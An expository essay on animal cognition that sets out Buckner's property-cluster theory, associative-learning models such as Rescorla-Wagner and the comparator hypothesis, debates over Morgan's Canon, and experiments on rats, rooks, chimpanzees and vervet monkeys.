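# Context sensitivity, inhibition and expectation monitoring as evidence of cognition in animals and machines

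## What counts as cognitive, and where the list of indicators comes from

Comparative psychology studies behaviour and mental processes across animal species. One of its oldest problems is how to tell whether an animal's behaviour comes from a cognitive process, such as consulting a mental map, or from associative learning, in which experience of how stimuli, responses and outcomes occur together strengthens or weakens the links between them. Researchers have developed many laboratory tests to distinguish the two. In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2015) drew eight indicators from these tests. Each is a property of behaviour or processing that is more likely if the process is cognitive than if it is not.

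A rat that avoids a place where it was once harmed shows why it is hard to decide what counts as cognitive. In the laboratory version, contextual fear conditioning, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse in a chamber, shocks its feet, and later places it in either the same chamber or a new one. The experimenter then measures how long the animal freezes. *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* (2022) reports that an animal that has learned will freeze in the chamber where it was shocked but not in a neutral one.

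On the associative reading, one or more separate cues in the chamber, such as a smell, a floor texture or a level of light, have become linked to shock. Meeting a linked cue again triggers freezing, and the rat doesn't need to know where it is. On the richer reading, the rat has combined the cues into a single representation of the place and learned that the place is dangerous. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* (2018) contrasts elemental representations, each of one stimulus, with configural representations, which bind several stimuli into a whole that the animal can learn about separately from its parts.

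An animal that freezes where it was shocked has not necessarily formed a representation of the place as a whole. Animals can acquire this fear without the hippocampus, a brain structure closely tied to memory for places and events, and *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* (2024) concludes that familiarity or learning about single cues can often explain it. But other evidence suggests that animals do form such a representation. If the shock comes the moment an animal enters an unfamiliar chamber, the animal learns little fear of the place, even though the smell, the floor and the lighting are all present. *Remote memory in a Bayesian model of context fear conditioning* (2024) reports that, in many experiments, letting the animal explore the chamber in an earlier session greatly reduced this failure. The animal probably needs time to assemble a representation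 of the chamber before it can connect the chamber with anything.

That result favours a configural representation, but it does not show that the rat reasons. *Elemental and Configural Associative Learning in Spatial Tasks* (2020) credits Sutherland and Rudy with a theory in which animals have two associative systems, one elemental and one configural. So two researchers could agree on what the rat has learned and still disagree about whether to call it cognitive.

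### Conditioning, representation and cognition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains the two common forms of associative learning with textbook cases. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because it has been associated with another. Dogs salivate at the taste of food without any training, and if a bell regularly accompanies the food, they come to salivate at the bell. In instrumental, or operant, conditioning, the consequences of an action change how readily the animal repeats it. A cat with a puzzle box that holds food tries many things and opens the box by accident. Over time, the successful movements grow stronger and the useless ones drop out. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike called this tendency the law of effect.

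On the associative reading, the rat's freezing is classical conditioning, because the shock comes whatever the rat does. If the rat learned to jump onto a ledge because jumping had ended the shock, that would be instrumental conditioning.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a representation as the encoding, and often the storage, of information. Representations let an animal act on more than it currently perceives, such as an expected outcome. Representations alone cannot distinguish cognition from association, because conditioning can involve them too. For example, a bell previously paired with food can call up a memory of the food.

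The word "cognition" has a broad use and a narrow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's broad definition, which covers the mechanisms by which animals take in, process, store and act on information from their surroundings. Conditioning fits this definition, because a dog that salivates at a bell has acquired, stored and acted on information about food. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise lists association among the core concepts of animal cognition.

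Buckner's definition is narrower: a cognitive process flexibly uses representations of relations among stimuli, whether contextual, temporal, spatial, abstract or across the senses. This excludes reflexes, imprinting and elemental conditioning. The broad definition is useful for marking out a field of study, and Buckner accepts that "cognitive" sometimes means little more than that cognitive scientists should be allowed to study something. But it doesn't help with the rat, which is cognitive in the broad sense on either reading. Neither definition mentions consciousness.

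### Standard Practice

Comparative psychologists have long worked with something like the narrow sense, and Buckner calls their method Standard Practice. Under it, researchers prefer associative explanations by default, so a plausible one overrides a cognitive interpretation. This preference is usually traced to Morgan's Canon, an 1894 rule against crediting animals with higher faculties where lower ones would do. Researchers must also rule out associative explanations in every case, because they presume that associative learning occurs throughout the animal kingdom. Finally, they assume that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, since otherwise an experiment designed to decide between them would make no sense.

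An experiment on scrub jays, birds that hide food and recover it later, illustrates the method. *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* (Buckner, 2011) describes how Raby and colleagues shut the birds in one or other of two compartments at breakfast time, so that each bird could learn which food, if any, to expect in each. When the birds had a chance to store food one evening, they put it mainly in the compartment where they had not received that food before, as if providing for the next morning. The experimenters had confined each bird the same number of times in both compartments, to guard against the possibility that the birds simply liked one better because of what had happened to them there.

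In the 2011 paper, Buckner defends the default preference for association by appealing to how widespread it is. Researchers have found basic conditioning in sea slugs, fruit flies, and even rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, so association is always a possible explanation. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, considers this reasoning circular, because association will look more widespread than it is if researchers choose it whenever associative and cognitive explanations fit the data equally well. Her objection has less force against the spinal cord results, which don't depend on that rule, than against the default preference itself. The prevalence of associative learning is a good reason to check for it every time, but a weaker reason to prefer it when both explanations fit the data.

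The assumption of exclusiveness, that a behaviour with an associative explanation cannot also have a cognitive one, has caused the most trouble. Modellers have built associative models so powerful that few behaviours seem beyond them. Buckner sets out the resulting threat as an argument that cognition probably does not exist. The argument is that associative models will probably explain all behaviour in the end, which under exclusiveness would leave none for cognition to explain, and that if cognition explains no behaviour, it does not exist.

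Buckner replies that "associative" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. In the first it describes a process in the animal, while in the second it describes how a theorist has built a model, using nodes that stand for stimuli and links that stand for associations. Such a model may describe a cognitive process in finer detail. This answers the argument, but psychologists still have to work out which associative models describe simple conditioning and which describe cognition. For that they need criteria that apply to the process itself, which Buckner tries to supply with his eight indicators.

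### The eight indicators

Buckner's list runs as follows.

1. Context sensitivity: the animal responds differently to the same cue in different circumstances.
2. Speed: it masters new problems quickly, without long trial and error.
3. Class formation: it sorts things into members and non-members of a category, so that its response drops sharply at the boundary instead of fading with perceptual similarity.
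4. Higher-order and abstract learning: it learns relations such as "same" and "different" and applies them to stimuli that look nothing like the trained ones.
5. Multi-modality: it combines information from different senses.
6. Inhibition: it holds back or reverses a strong or previously rewarded response when that response no longer serves.
7. Monotonic integration: it arranges items along an ordered dimension, such as size or social rank, and uses the order to choose between items it has never compared.
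8. Expectation generation and monitoring: it forms expectations about regularities in its surroundings and reacts when events break them.

Each item on the list began as something that a laboratory test requires of an animal. Multi-modality, for example, comes from a test of whether horses recognise one another as individuals or respond only to single familiar cues. Proops, McComb and Reby led a familiar horse past the subject and out of sight, then played a call from a loudspeaker in the direction it had gone. The call was either that horse's or another's. The subjects looked sooner, longer and more often when the call did not match the horse they had seen. They could do this only by combining what they saw with what they heard, and Buckner takes that requirement as the indicator. He did the same with tests of tool use, navigation, concept learning and other abilities, and he describes the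 resulting list as the field's current "stereotype" of cognition.

Buckner wants an account of how cognition works as well as what it achieves. He therefore rejects the simpler definition of cognition as whatever passes the tests, because a system would then count as cognitive however it managed to pass. He also rejects definitions by style of model, such as rules and symbols versus links and nodes, because each notation is powerful enough to express both associative and cognitive processes. In the 2011 paper, Buckner notes that Shanks and Pearson rewrote the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard mathematical model of conditioning, as a set of rules in a computer program. Its predictions stayed the same, so the difference in notation cannot be the difference between association and cognition.

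His own procedure alternates between tests and mechanisms. Scientists collect the behaviours they want to explain and work out a minimal set of capacities that would produce them. They then check whether animals with some of these capacities tend to have the others, and look for a mechanism that would explain why. If one capacity has a separate mechanism, they can remove it from the list without giving up the theory.

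The eight indicators are drawn from psychologists' habits, so they may only reflect accidents of the field's history. Buckner himself raises the possibility that psychologists group these abilities together only because behaviourist theory, around 1970, could predict none of them. To answer this worry, he needs a reason to think that the category exists in nature.

### Cognition as a property cluster

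Philosophers call a category a natural kind when it picks out a real grouping, one in which findings about some members carry over to others. On the homeostatic property cluster account, which Buckner takes from the philosopher Richard Boyd, a category qualifies if it is the largest class of things in which a significant number of scientifically interesting properties occur together because at least one shared mechanism produces them. Unlike the strict definitions many philosophers have looked for, this account doesn't require every member to have any particular property. "Things about the size of a toaster" is not a natural kind, because hardly anything else follows from being that size.

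Buckner explains the idea through metals. Metals tend to conduct heat and electricity well, and to be solid, opaque, shiny, dense and ductile at room temperature. Chemists used the category long before they could explain these properties by the atoms' partly filled outer electron shells. These shells cause the atoms to form a lattice where the outer energy bands of neighbouring atoms overlap and electrons can flow freely. Gold, nickel and lithium have very different nuclei but share this arrangement. They show the typical properties to different degrees, and mercury is liquid at room temperature but is still a metal, because variation in the same outer electron structure accounts for the differences in melting point and conductance.

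Cognition would then be a general category, like metal, and abilities such as cognitive mapping, concept learning and episodic memory would be kinds of cognition, as gold and nickel are kinds of metal. These abilities look very different, but on Buckner's account they share a mechanism that encodes relations among stimuli rapidly and efficiently. The evidence for this comparison is incomplete. Chemists can explain what metals have in common by their electron shells, but neuroscientists still have rival candidates for the mechanism of cognition, and whether the eight properties cluster remains an empirical question.

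On the cluster view, a process can be cognitive without showing all eight indicators, just as mercury is a metal without being solid, but one or two indicators in isolation are not enough. Each indicator should appear only on tasks that contain what it requires, so researchers should not expect monotonic integration on a task with no ordering. Buckner treats the list as tentative and expects researchers to find more properties that belong on it.

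These rules leave a good deal to judgement. Buckner does not say how many indicators a process must show to count as cognitive, and researchers could use the rule about raw materials to excuse almost any missing indicator after the fact. A researcher can guard against this by stating before the experiment which indicators the task gives the animal a fair chance to show.

### Fast but narrow learning: conditioned taste aversion

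Buckner uses conditioned taste aversion to show why one indicator is not enough. In this kind of learning, an animal that falls ill after eating a food develops a lasting avoidance of it. Animals learn this aversion quickly. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink sweetened grape Kool-Aid and thirty minutes later injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea-like illness. Two days later, the mice chose between the flavoured drink and water. Those that had first tasted the flavour on the day of the illness strongly avoided it after that single pairing. Animals can learn such aversions even when several hours separate the meal from the sickness.

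Judged by its speed, this learning would count as cognitive, but its range makes it harder to classify. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever the rats licked it. They then made some of the rats ill with lithium or radiation and gave others a shock to the feet. When they tested the cues separately, the sick rats mainly avoided the taste and the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and sounds, without the rats learning any association.

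Miller and Domjan closed that gap in 1981. They gave each rat a single trial in which either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin came before illness or shock. The next day they gave each of these rats the other treatment, illness or shock, so that all of them had experienced both. A separate group received only harmless saline injections. In the test several days later, the rats drank almost nothing when the cue was a light that had preceded shock or a taste that had preceded illness. They showed no sign of learning in the other two combinations. Using a cardboard surface in place of the light, Domjan and colleagues found the same kind of selectivity in one-day-old rat pups, which are unlikely to have learned it from experience with food.

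Taste aversion is not completely rigid. In the study by Zimmerman and colleagues, mice that had drunk the flavour on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water after the illness, so their history with a food changed what they learned from one bad experience. But the fast learning still works on a narrow set of cues, which is Buckner's main reason for excluding it. He also suggests, tentatively and without citing an experiment, that taste aversions "appear to lack" the capacity for rapid inhibition, so his case against taste aversion rests mostly on its narrowness.

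The same reasoning applies to the rat in the chamber. Garcia and Koelling found that rats associate shock with lights and sounds as selectively as they associate illness with tastes. A single shock can also be enough to make an animal fear a place. Buckner accordingly lists fear conditioning, along with imprinting and taste aversion, among the forms of learning that are rapid but not flexible. The speed with which the rat learned its fear therefore does little to show which reading is right. Testing whether the rat treats the same cue differently when the surroundings change would be more informative.

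## Stating the associative and cognitive explanations precisely

An experiment can decide between the two readings of the rat's fear only if they predict different results. "It is only association" predicts nothing by itself, because an animal could form many associations that lead to different behaviour. In *Rational or associative?* (2006), the philosopher David Papineau and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes illustrate the problem with an experiment on imitation in Japanese quail. Akins and Zentall let untrained quail watch another quail work a lever with its beak or its feet. Half of the observers saw this demonstrator get food for it, and half saw it get nothing. When the observers had their own turn at the lever, only those that had seen the demonstrator get food tended to use its method.

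The cognitive explanation is that the observing birds wanted food and had worked out how to get it. Papineau and Heyes found an associative explanation, even though the observers had neither touched the lever nor eaten anything while they watched, which seems to rule out conditioning. Quail feed in groups, so the sight of another bird eating may have become rewarding in itself. If quail also tend to copy what they see, this reward would strengthen the copying only in birds that saw the demonstrator eat.

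Papineau and Heyes then proposed a test. Pecking and stepping would produce different foods, and the observers would eat their fill of one before their turn at the lever. If watching had only strengthened an urge to peck or step, the meal should make no difference. If the birds expected a particular food from each action, they should do less of the action that produced the food they had just eaten. However, a second associative model, which links each action to its outcome, also predicts this. The test could therefore rule out either associative model, but not associative explanations in general.

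### The Rescorla-Wagner rule and forward blocking

The Rescorla-Wagner model, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, is much more specific. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, calls it the most influential model of associative learning. It divides an experiment into trials and gives every cue, such as a light or a tone, an associative strength, which measures how strongly the cue predicts an outcome such as food. In the notation that Navarro uses in *RW1972*, slightly simplified, the strength of each cue present on a trial changes by this amount:

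ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the cue's associative strength, and ΔV is the change in it.
- α is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.
- λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is zero on trials without the outcome.
- ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present.

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurred and the one the animal expected. Learning is fast when the error is large and stops when it reaches zero. Because all the cues present contribute to the expectation, a cue that already predicts the outcome reduces the error, and the animal learns less about the other cues.

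This produces an effect called blocking, or forward blocking. When a light comes before food on several trials, and the light and a tone then come before food together, animals learn less about the tone than animals that had no earlier training with the light. The rule predicts this. If λ is 100 and αβ is 0.5 for both cues, the error on the first trial with the light alone is 100, so the light's strength rises from 0 to 50. The next error is 50, and the strength rises to 75, then to 87.5 and 93.75. When the tone joins the light on the fifth trial, the error is only 6.25. Each cue gains half of that, which leaves the tone at 3.125 and brings the combined strength to 100, so learning stops.

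If an animal encounters the light and tone together from the start, the first error is 100 and each cue gains 50. The tone therefore reaches 50 without the earlier training and about 3 with it. If the tone alone came before food, its strength would approach 100. The rule also predicts overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a cue when another cue accompanies it.

A person in the animal's place might reason that the light already explained the food. The rule gives the same result by subtraction, so forward blocking is poor evidence of reasoning. Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, cites demonstrations of forward blocking in honeybees, garden snails and flatworms.

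### Backward blocking and the comparator hypothesis

Backward blocking reverses the order of training. Animals first receive food after the light and tone together, and then after the light alone. Afterwards they respond less to the tone, as if they had concluded that the light was responsible for the food all along.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this. With the same numbers as before, both cues have a strength of 50 after the first phase. On the next trial only the light is present, the error is 50, and the light's strength rises to 75. The tone is absent, so its strength stays at 50 however many of these trials follow. The rule therefore predicts that the animal will respond to the tone as strongly as it did after the first phase.

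One solution is to assume that animals can learn about absent cues. The light and tone have occurred together, so the light can remind the animal of the tone. If remembered but absent cues have a negative learning rate, the tone loses strength as the light gains it. The table shows the result with a rate of −0.25 for the absent tone.

| Trials with the light alone | Light | Tone, original rule | Tone, revised rule |
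|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 50 | 31.25 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 50 | 28.125 |

Buckner reports that several associative models came to produce backward blocking by relying on the two cues having occurred together. Researchers who favoured a cognitive explanation responded with a harder test, higher-order backward blocking, in which the two critical cues, A and B, never occur together. The animal first gets food after cues A and X, then food after X and B, and finally no food after B alone. Since B alone produced no food, X was probably responsible for the food in the second phase. X could then account for the food in the first phase too, which leaves less reason to credit A. Animals do respond less to A after this training.

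The extended comparator hypothesis, which Denniston and colleagues proposed in 2001, can also reproduce this effect. On this model, an animal stores links between events that occur close together. When it later meets a cue, its response depends on how that cue's link to food compares with the links of other cues that accompanied it in the past. In ordinary backward blocking, the tone's link to food is as strong as before, but the animal responds less to the tone because the light's link to food is now stronger.

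The model is "extended" because the comparison cues have comparison cues of their own. The response to A depends on a comparison with X, and the weight of X depends on a further comparison with B. Presenting B without food weakens B, which gives X more weight and reduces the response to A.

Rescorla and Wagner left open how associative strength turns into behaviour, and Gershman shows that their rule's predictions depend on the answer. In several experiments, giving animals extra food or shocks between trials reduced their response to a cue, although the cue still predicted the outcome as well as before. If animals respond to the combined strength of the cue and its surroundings, the Rescorla-Wagner rule wrongly predicts no change in their final level of responding. If they respond to the strength of the cue alone, the rule predicts the drop but conflicts with an experiment Rescorla published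 in 2000, in which the outcome came equally often with and without the cue. The animals then responded about as much to the training chamber as to the cue, but in a new chamber they responded more to the cue than to the chamber alone. Researchers therefore need to add a response rule to the Rescorla-Wagner rule before they can test it as an explanation.

### The dispute over what counts as associative

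Associative models now cover even choices between items that an animal has never compared. The extended comparator hypothesis is hard to classify because it seems both associative and cognitive. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *Causal cognition in human and nonhuman animals*, concluded that the evidence from animals fits neither the traditional associative picture nor the inferential one. According to Buckner, they counted the hypothesis as associative because it builds on how close events are in space and time, and as cognitive because it requires structured processing at the moment of response, which associationists had traditionally avoided.

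Even the Rescorla-Wagner rule has a cognitive interpretation, because the strength it learns can match a quantity used in theories of causal reasoning. Gershman shows that, in a simple setting with one cue, the cue's strength settles at the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without the cue. This difference equals the probability that the cue is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome, provided that the cue never makes the outcome less likely and that no hidden factor causes both the cue and the outcome.

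Papineau and Heyes would drop the general contrast between associative and cognitive explanations. They note that conditioning can also involve representations, and they reject defining a rational animal as one that can draw unlimited inferences, because any real brain has limits. They would have researchers ask which inferences a particular mechanism allows. For example, a quail that has linked the sight of pecking with the sight of food has useful information, but classical conditioning alone would not let it use that information to choose its own actions.

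According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mike Dacey treats "association" as a "highly abstract filler term" that many different mechanisms could fill. If he is right, saying that an animal has associated a light with food doesn't explain how it did so. Even this usage is open to dispute, since *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) defines an association as a measurable fact about how events are distributed in time, rather than as a connection in the mind.

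Buckner wants to keep the contrast, and he answers Penn and Povinelli that the comparator model may describe how a cognitive process is implemented. The model's success shows that a system making these comparisons could produce higher-order backward blocking, but it does not show that animals work this way or what else their mechanism can do. To use the model as a deflationary explanation, which rejects a cognitive process in favor of a simpler one, a researcher would have to show that animals make the comparisons with a mechanism that lacks the other indicators of cognition. If the mechanism also produces indicators such as sensitivity to context and rapid inhibition, the model is a detailed description of cognition.

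In his 2011 paper, Buckner also restricts what should count as associative to what biologically realistic networks could learn under realistic conditions, because a network with unlimited nodes, ideal training and unlimited time could learn almost anything.

The implementation reply is sound, but it could be used to defend any cognitive hypothesis against any associative model unless someone tests for the other indicators. It also depends on those indicators occurring together. If they have separate mechanisms, the general contrast between associative and cognitive explanations will be of little use, and the proposal to study particular mechanisms will look better.

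### Reasons for preferring the associative explanation

When two well-specified explanations fit the data equally well, researchers have turned to Morgan's Canon, the principle of preferring explanations that appeal to lower faculties. Conwy Lloyd Morgan ranked instinct lowest, intelligence guided by associative learning in the middle, and reason highest.

Morgan thought that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse, which would make lower faculties more common. According to Heyes, the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this doesn't follow from Morgan's own account of evolution, in which any faculty can grow or shrink from one species to another. A species could therefore also have the higher faculty without the lower.

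Sober has suggested a clearer meaning for "higher". One mechanism is higher than another if it makes possible everything the other does and more. Buckner uses this to explain why comparative psychologists control their experiments so carefully. They try to create situations where the higher mechanism's extra abilities would show, and if those abilities do not appear, that is evidence against the cognitive explanation. This is a good reason to run the experiment, but it gives no reason to prefer either explanation when both mechanisms would produce the observed behaviour, because that behaviour does not test for the extra abilities. It is also an open question whether real associative and cognitive mechanisms are related in this way.

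Simplicity doesn't settle the choice either, because it comes in several kinds. Heyes, drawing on the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, points out that an associative explanation may involve fewer kinds of process but need more repetitions of them, or place a greater load on memory. Morgan thought that human-like explanations were often simpler, and he rejected simplicity as a way to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from research on whether chimpanzees understand what others think. Tomasello and Call favour the view that chimpanzees do understand, because it explains many experiments at once, whereas the rival view needs a new learned rule for each.

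The wide distribution of conditioning is a better argument, and Mikhalevich's charge of circularity does not apply to the best evidence for it. In a survey of vertebrates that Heyes describes, Macphail looked for carefully controlled demonstrations of classical and instrumental conditioning, and then for effects such as blocking and overshadowing. He found evidence of associative learning in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. The ideal control for such experiments is a second group of animals that gets the same number of lights and food pellets, but at unrelated times. If only the animals for which the light predicts food come to respond to the light, we can conclude, without relying on a default rule, that they have learned the connection.

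Still, an animal that can form associations may not have used one in the case being studied. Heyes also reports Fitzpatrick's point that evolutionary arguments can favour either side. Large brains need a lot of energy, which suggests that complex mental processes are rare. But a species is more likely to have them if it already has a large brain, a complicated social life or close relatives with the ability in question.

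Taken strictly, the Canon would sometimes count against association too. Blaisdell and Weiss's *The Interface between Learning and Cognition* (2011) makes the evidence of conditioning in disconnected spinal cords look less secure. The experimenters touched a rat's leg and then shocked the rat, which later tolerated more pain. Jim Grau suggested that the shocks may only have kept the spinal cord from getting used to the touch, which would not require an association. Buckner notes that Allen, Grau and Meagher later argued at length that the learning is associative. Researchers settle such questions with further experiments, not by automatically preferring the lower process.

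Heyes concludes that researchers should always consider associative learning as an explanation but never assume it by default. She criticises researchers who assume that animals have simple minds, and also those who credit animals with "understanding" something without mentioning associative learning. The second mistake is easy to make with apes, because their behaviour looks so much like ours. But associative learning seems to contribute to complicated human decisions as well. In one brain-imaging study she describes, people chose between two options with advice from an unseen partner. Activity in part of the brain fitted a model in which they used prediction errors to learn how far to trust the advice.

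### Unlimited associative learning and the null hypothesis

Standard Practice requires researchers to rule out associative learning first, so many of them call associative learning the "null hypothesis". The philosopher Marta Halina argues against this practice in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022). Her argument starts from a capacity that Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka and their colleagues call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this capacity can learn about new combinations of stimuli and new patterns of action, connect events separated in time, and build new learning on what it has already learned. It can form a practically unlimited number of associations. Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute the capacity to almost all vertebrates and to some arthropods and cephalopods, and they also propose it as a marker of consciousness.

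Halina applies the idea to an experiment on rooks by Amanda Seed and colleagues. The birds had to get food out of a clear tube that contained a working trap and a harmless one. In one version the food could slide over the top of the harmless trap, and in the other it fell through the trap's open bottom. Seven of the eight rooks learned to solve the version they started with and then solved the other. But they might have been following a rule such as "avoid the hole with the black disc", which worked for both versions, so the researchers gave them two more tubes that no single rule of this kind would solve. Only one bird, Guillem, succeeded with both.

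Guillem's success counts against simple rules about visible cues, so by the usual method it is evidence of causal reasoning. Halina argues that unlimited associative learning could also explain it. On Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, an animal with this capacity forms a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict what it will sense, and learns from its prediction errors, especially the reliable ones. Young crows and their relatives spend much of their time handling objects, and they learn that solid things never pass through each other and that unsupported things fall, while a barrier's colour predicts little. A rook should therefore learn the physical regularities more easily than arbitrary cues, and could apply them to a tube that looks new.

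The usual method would now require researchers to rule out unlimited associative learning as well. Halina thinks they should give up the method. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is that the variable under study made no difference and other variation produced the result. Researchers start from this hypothesis because they can calculate how often such variation would produce a difference as large as the one they found. Associative learning, by contrast, is a claim about what causes the behaviour, so it needs evidence just as its rivals do. Halina accepts that the presence of associative learning in related species may sometimes make it the best explanation available.

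She also objects that the usual method considers too few explanations. An animal that isn't relying on simple associations need not reason as an adult human does. Seed and colleagues suggested that Guillem might understand that objects are solid without understanding gravity, since young children can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Halina recommends "signature testing", in which researchers compare the errors, biases and limits that each mechanism would produce, as well as the successes.

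Halina's argument about the null hypothesis is convincing, but her explanation of Guillem's success is much weaker. If rooks learn physical regularities so easily, it is hard to see why six of the seven failed to solve both of the last two tubes. Halina acknowledges this puzzle and suggests that the task may have been too unlike anything the birds meet in nature. "Unlimited associative learning" will remain about as vague as "it is only association" until someone specifies what a rook has learned and when it will apply it.

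### Writing two hypotheses that predict different results

A specific associative model is useful because its predictions can turn out to be wrong. Blaisdell and Weiss describe a model in which rats learn sequences through generalisation and links between pairs of items. It explained much of the early data but not later results from Fountain's laboratory, where rats chose among eight options in sequences built from nested rules.

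Heyes uses an experiment on chimpanzees to show how to set an associative explanation against a cognitive one. Horner and colleagues let six females choose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought a slice of banana for both the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other brought banana for the chooser only. The chimpanzees preferred the token that fed both, but chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others. Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Each chimpanzee heard the rustle just before she ate, so she may have come to like the sound and preferred the token that fed both because it produced the sound twice.

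The following procedure generalises her treatment of the case.

1. Describe both mechanisms in full. The associative hypothesis should name the cues, the outcome, what the animal learns and how this affects its behaviour. Here, the rustle becomes rewarding through its link with banana, and two rustles strengthen a choice more than one. The cognitive hypothesis should be equally specific about what the animal represents and how it uses it. Here, the chooser knows that her partner will get food, and cares about it.
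2. Find something that matters on one hypothesis and not on the other. If the chooser only likes the sound, it should make no difference whether the partner gets anything to eat.
3. Change that one thing and keep the rest the same. Heyes suggests playing the rustle from the partner's enclosure while the chooser can see that the partner has no food. The preference should continue if it depends on the sound and disappear if it depends on the partner's needs.
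4. Write down the predictions before running the experiment, including the mistakes that each mechanism should cause and any result that would count against both.
5. Check that the experiment could detect a difference if there were one. Horner and colleagues found that the chimpanzees were no more generous to relatives, close companions or partners who had recently favoured them. This fits the rustling hypothesis, but Heyes warns that the measure may have been too crude to pick up small differences, and there were only six animals.

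## Testing sensitivity to context

Context sensitivity is the first indicator on Buckner's list. The context that changes what a cue means may be a place, the time since some event, or the behaviour of nearby animals. Buckner describes context sensitivity as a prerequisite for many of the most studied cognitive abilities. For example, an animal with a mental map has to place itself among landmarks, and an animal making a tool may have to repeat a movement until it completes one stage of the job.

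The basic test is to keep the cue the same and change the situation. This is harder than it sounds because animals also learn about the situations themselves, separately from the cue.

### Controlling for what the context predicts by itself

Suppose a tone is followed by food in a striped chamber and by nothing in a plain one. A rat will learn to respond to the tone mainly in the striped chamber, but it may have learned only that the striped chamber is a good place for food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats the chamber as another cue and adds its associative strength to the tone's, so it also predicts a stronger response there.

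An experimenter can remove this problem by adding a light with the opposite arrangement.

| | Striped chamber | Plain chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Food | No food |
| Light | No food | Food |

If the four kinds of trial are equally common, each cue and each chamber comes with food half the time. Adding up separate strengths can no longer produce the right responses, because the striped chamber would need the greater strength for the rat to respond more to the tone there than in the plain one, but the plain chamber would need the greater strength for the rat to respond more to the light there. A rat that gets all four right must have learned something about the combinations of cue and chamber.

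Researchers who study wild animals can seldom balance their trials this neatly. They usually play the same recording in different situations and compare the responses.

### Vervet monkeys and their alarm calls

Vervets are African monkeys that give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of these calls to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was present. They reported in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) that the monkeys ran into trees after leopard alarms, looked up after eagle alarms and looked down after snake alarms. The responses also depended on where the listener was. The primatology blog The Prancing Papio (2011) summarises the most characteristic responses.

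| Alarm call | Listener on the ground | Listener in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | Runs up into a tree | Climbs higher and looks down |
| Eagle | Looks up and runs into bushes | Looks up and sometimes runs out of the tree |
| Snake | Looks down | Looks down |

If each call triggered one fixed movement, the two columns would be the same. Location alone can't explain the responses either, because monkeys in the same place responded differently to different calls. But an eagle call warns of an eagle wherever the listener is, and only the safest escape changes. The result is therefore good evidence that vervets adjust their response to their position, but weaker evidence that their position changes how they interpret the call.

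*Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes a later experiment that tested whether vervets take account of who is calling. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's leopard alarm to another when there was no leopard, and the listener soon stopped responding. She still responded strongly to the same monkey's eagle alarm, so she had not simply learned to ignore that caller.

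The result was different for two calls that vervets give when they meet a neighbouring group. The "wrr" is a long trill, and the "chutter" is a call that females often give when the meeting turns aggressive. They sound different, but both indicate that another group is near. A listener that had stopped responding to one monkey's false wrrs also responded little to that monkey's chutter. In Cheney and Seyfarth's account, the calls with a shared meaning concerned neighbouring groups, though Buckner describes them as false snake alarms.

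Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets compare calls by what they stand for, but association could also explain their results. Some meetings between groups begin with wrrs and escalate into fights with chutters, so a listener could have linked the two calls by hearing them together. Her reduced response to wrrs might then have spread to chutters. Two calls that share a meaning but never occur together would make a better test.

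Callers also vary their behaviour with their audience. In *Vervet Monkey Alarm Calls*, captive females that saw a predator called more often when they were with their own offspring than with an unrelated juvenile. Males called more when they were with females than with other males. Buckner adds that vervets tend not to call when alone. These results rule out a reflex that the sight of a predator always sets off, but they don't show that callers intend to inform anyone. A mother may simply be more agitated when her offspring is in danger. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that monkeys do not call to change what others know or believe.

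### Doubts about what the calls mean

In *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, the primatologist Julia Fischer (2020) disputes the common interpretation of the vervet experiments as evidence that monkey calls resemble words. She compares the calls to smoke, which indicates fire because the two regularly occur together, not because anyone uses smoke as a symbol. The calls are also less specific than they first seemed. A statistical analysis matched 98.7% of female alarm calls to the right kind of predator, but accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers included similar calls from fights.

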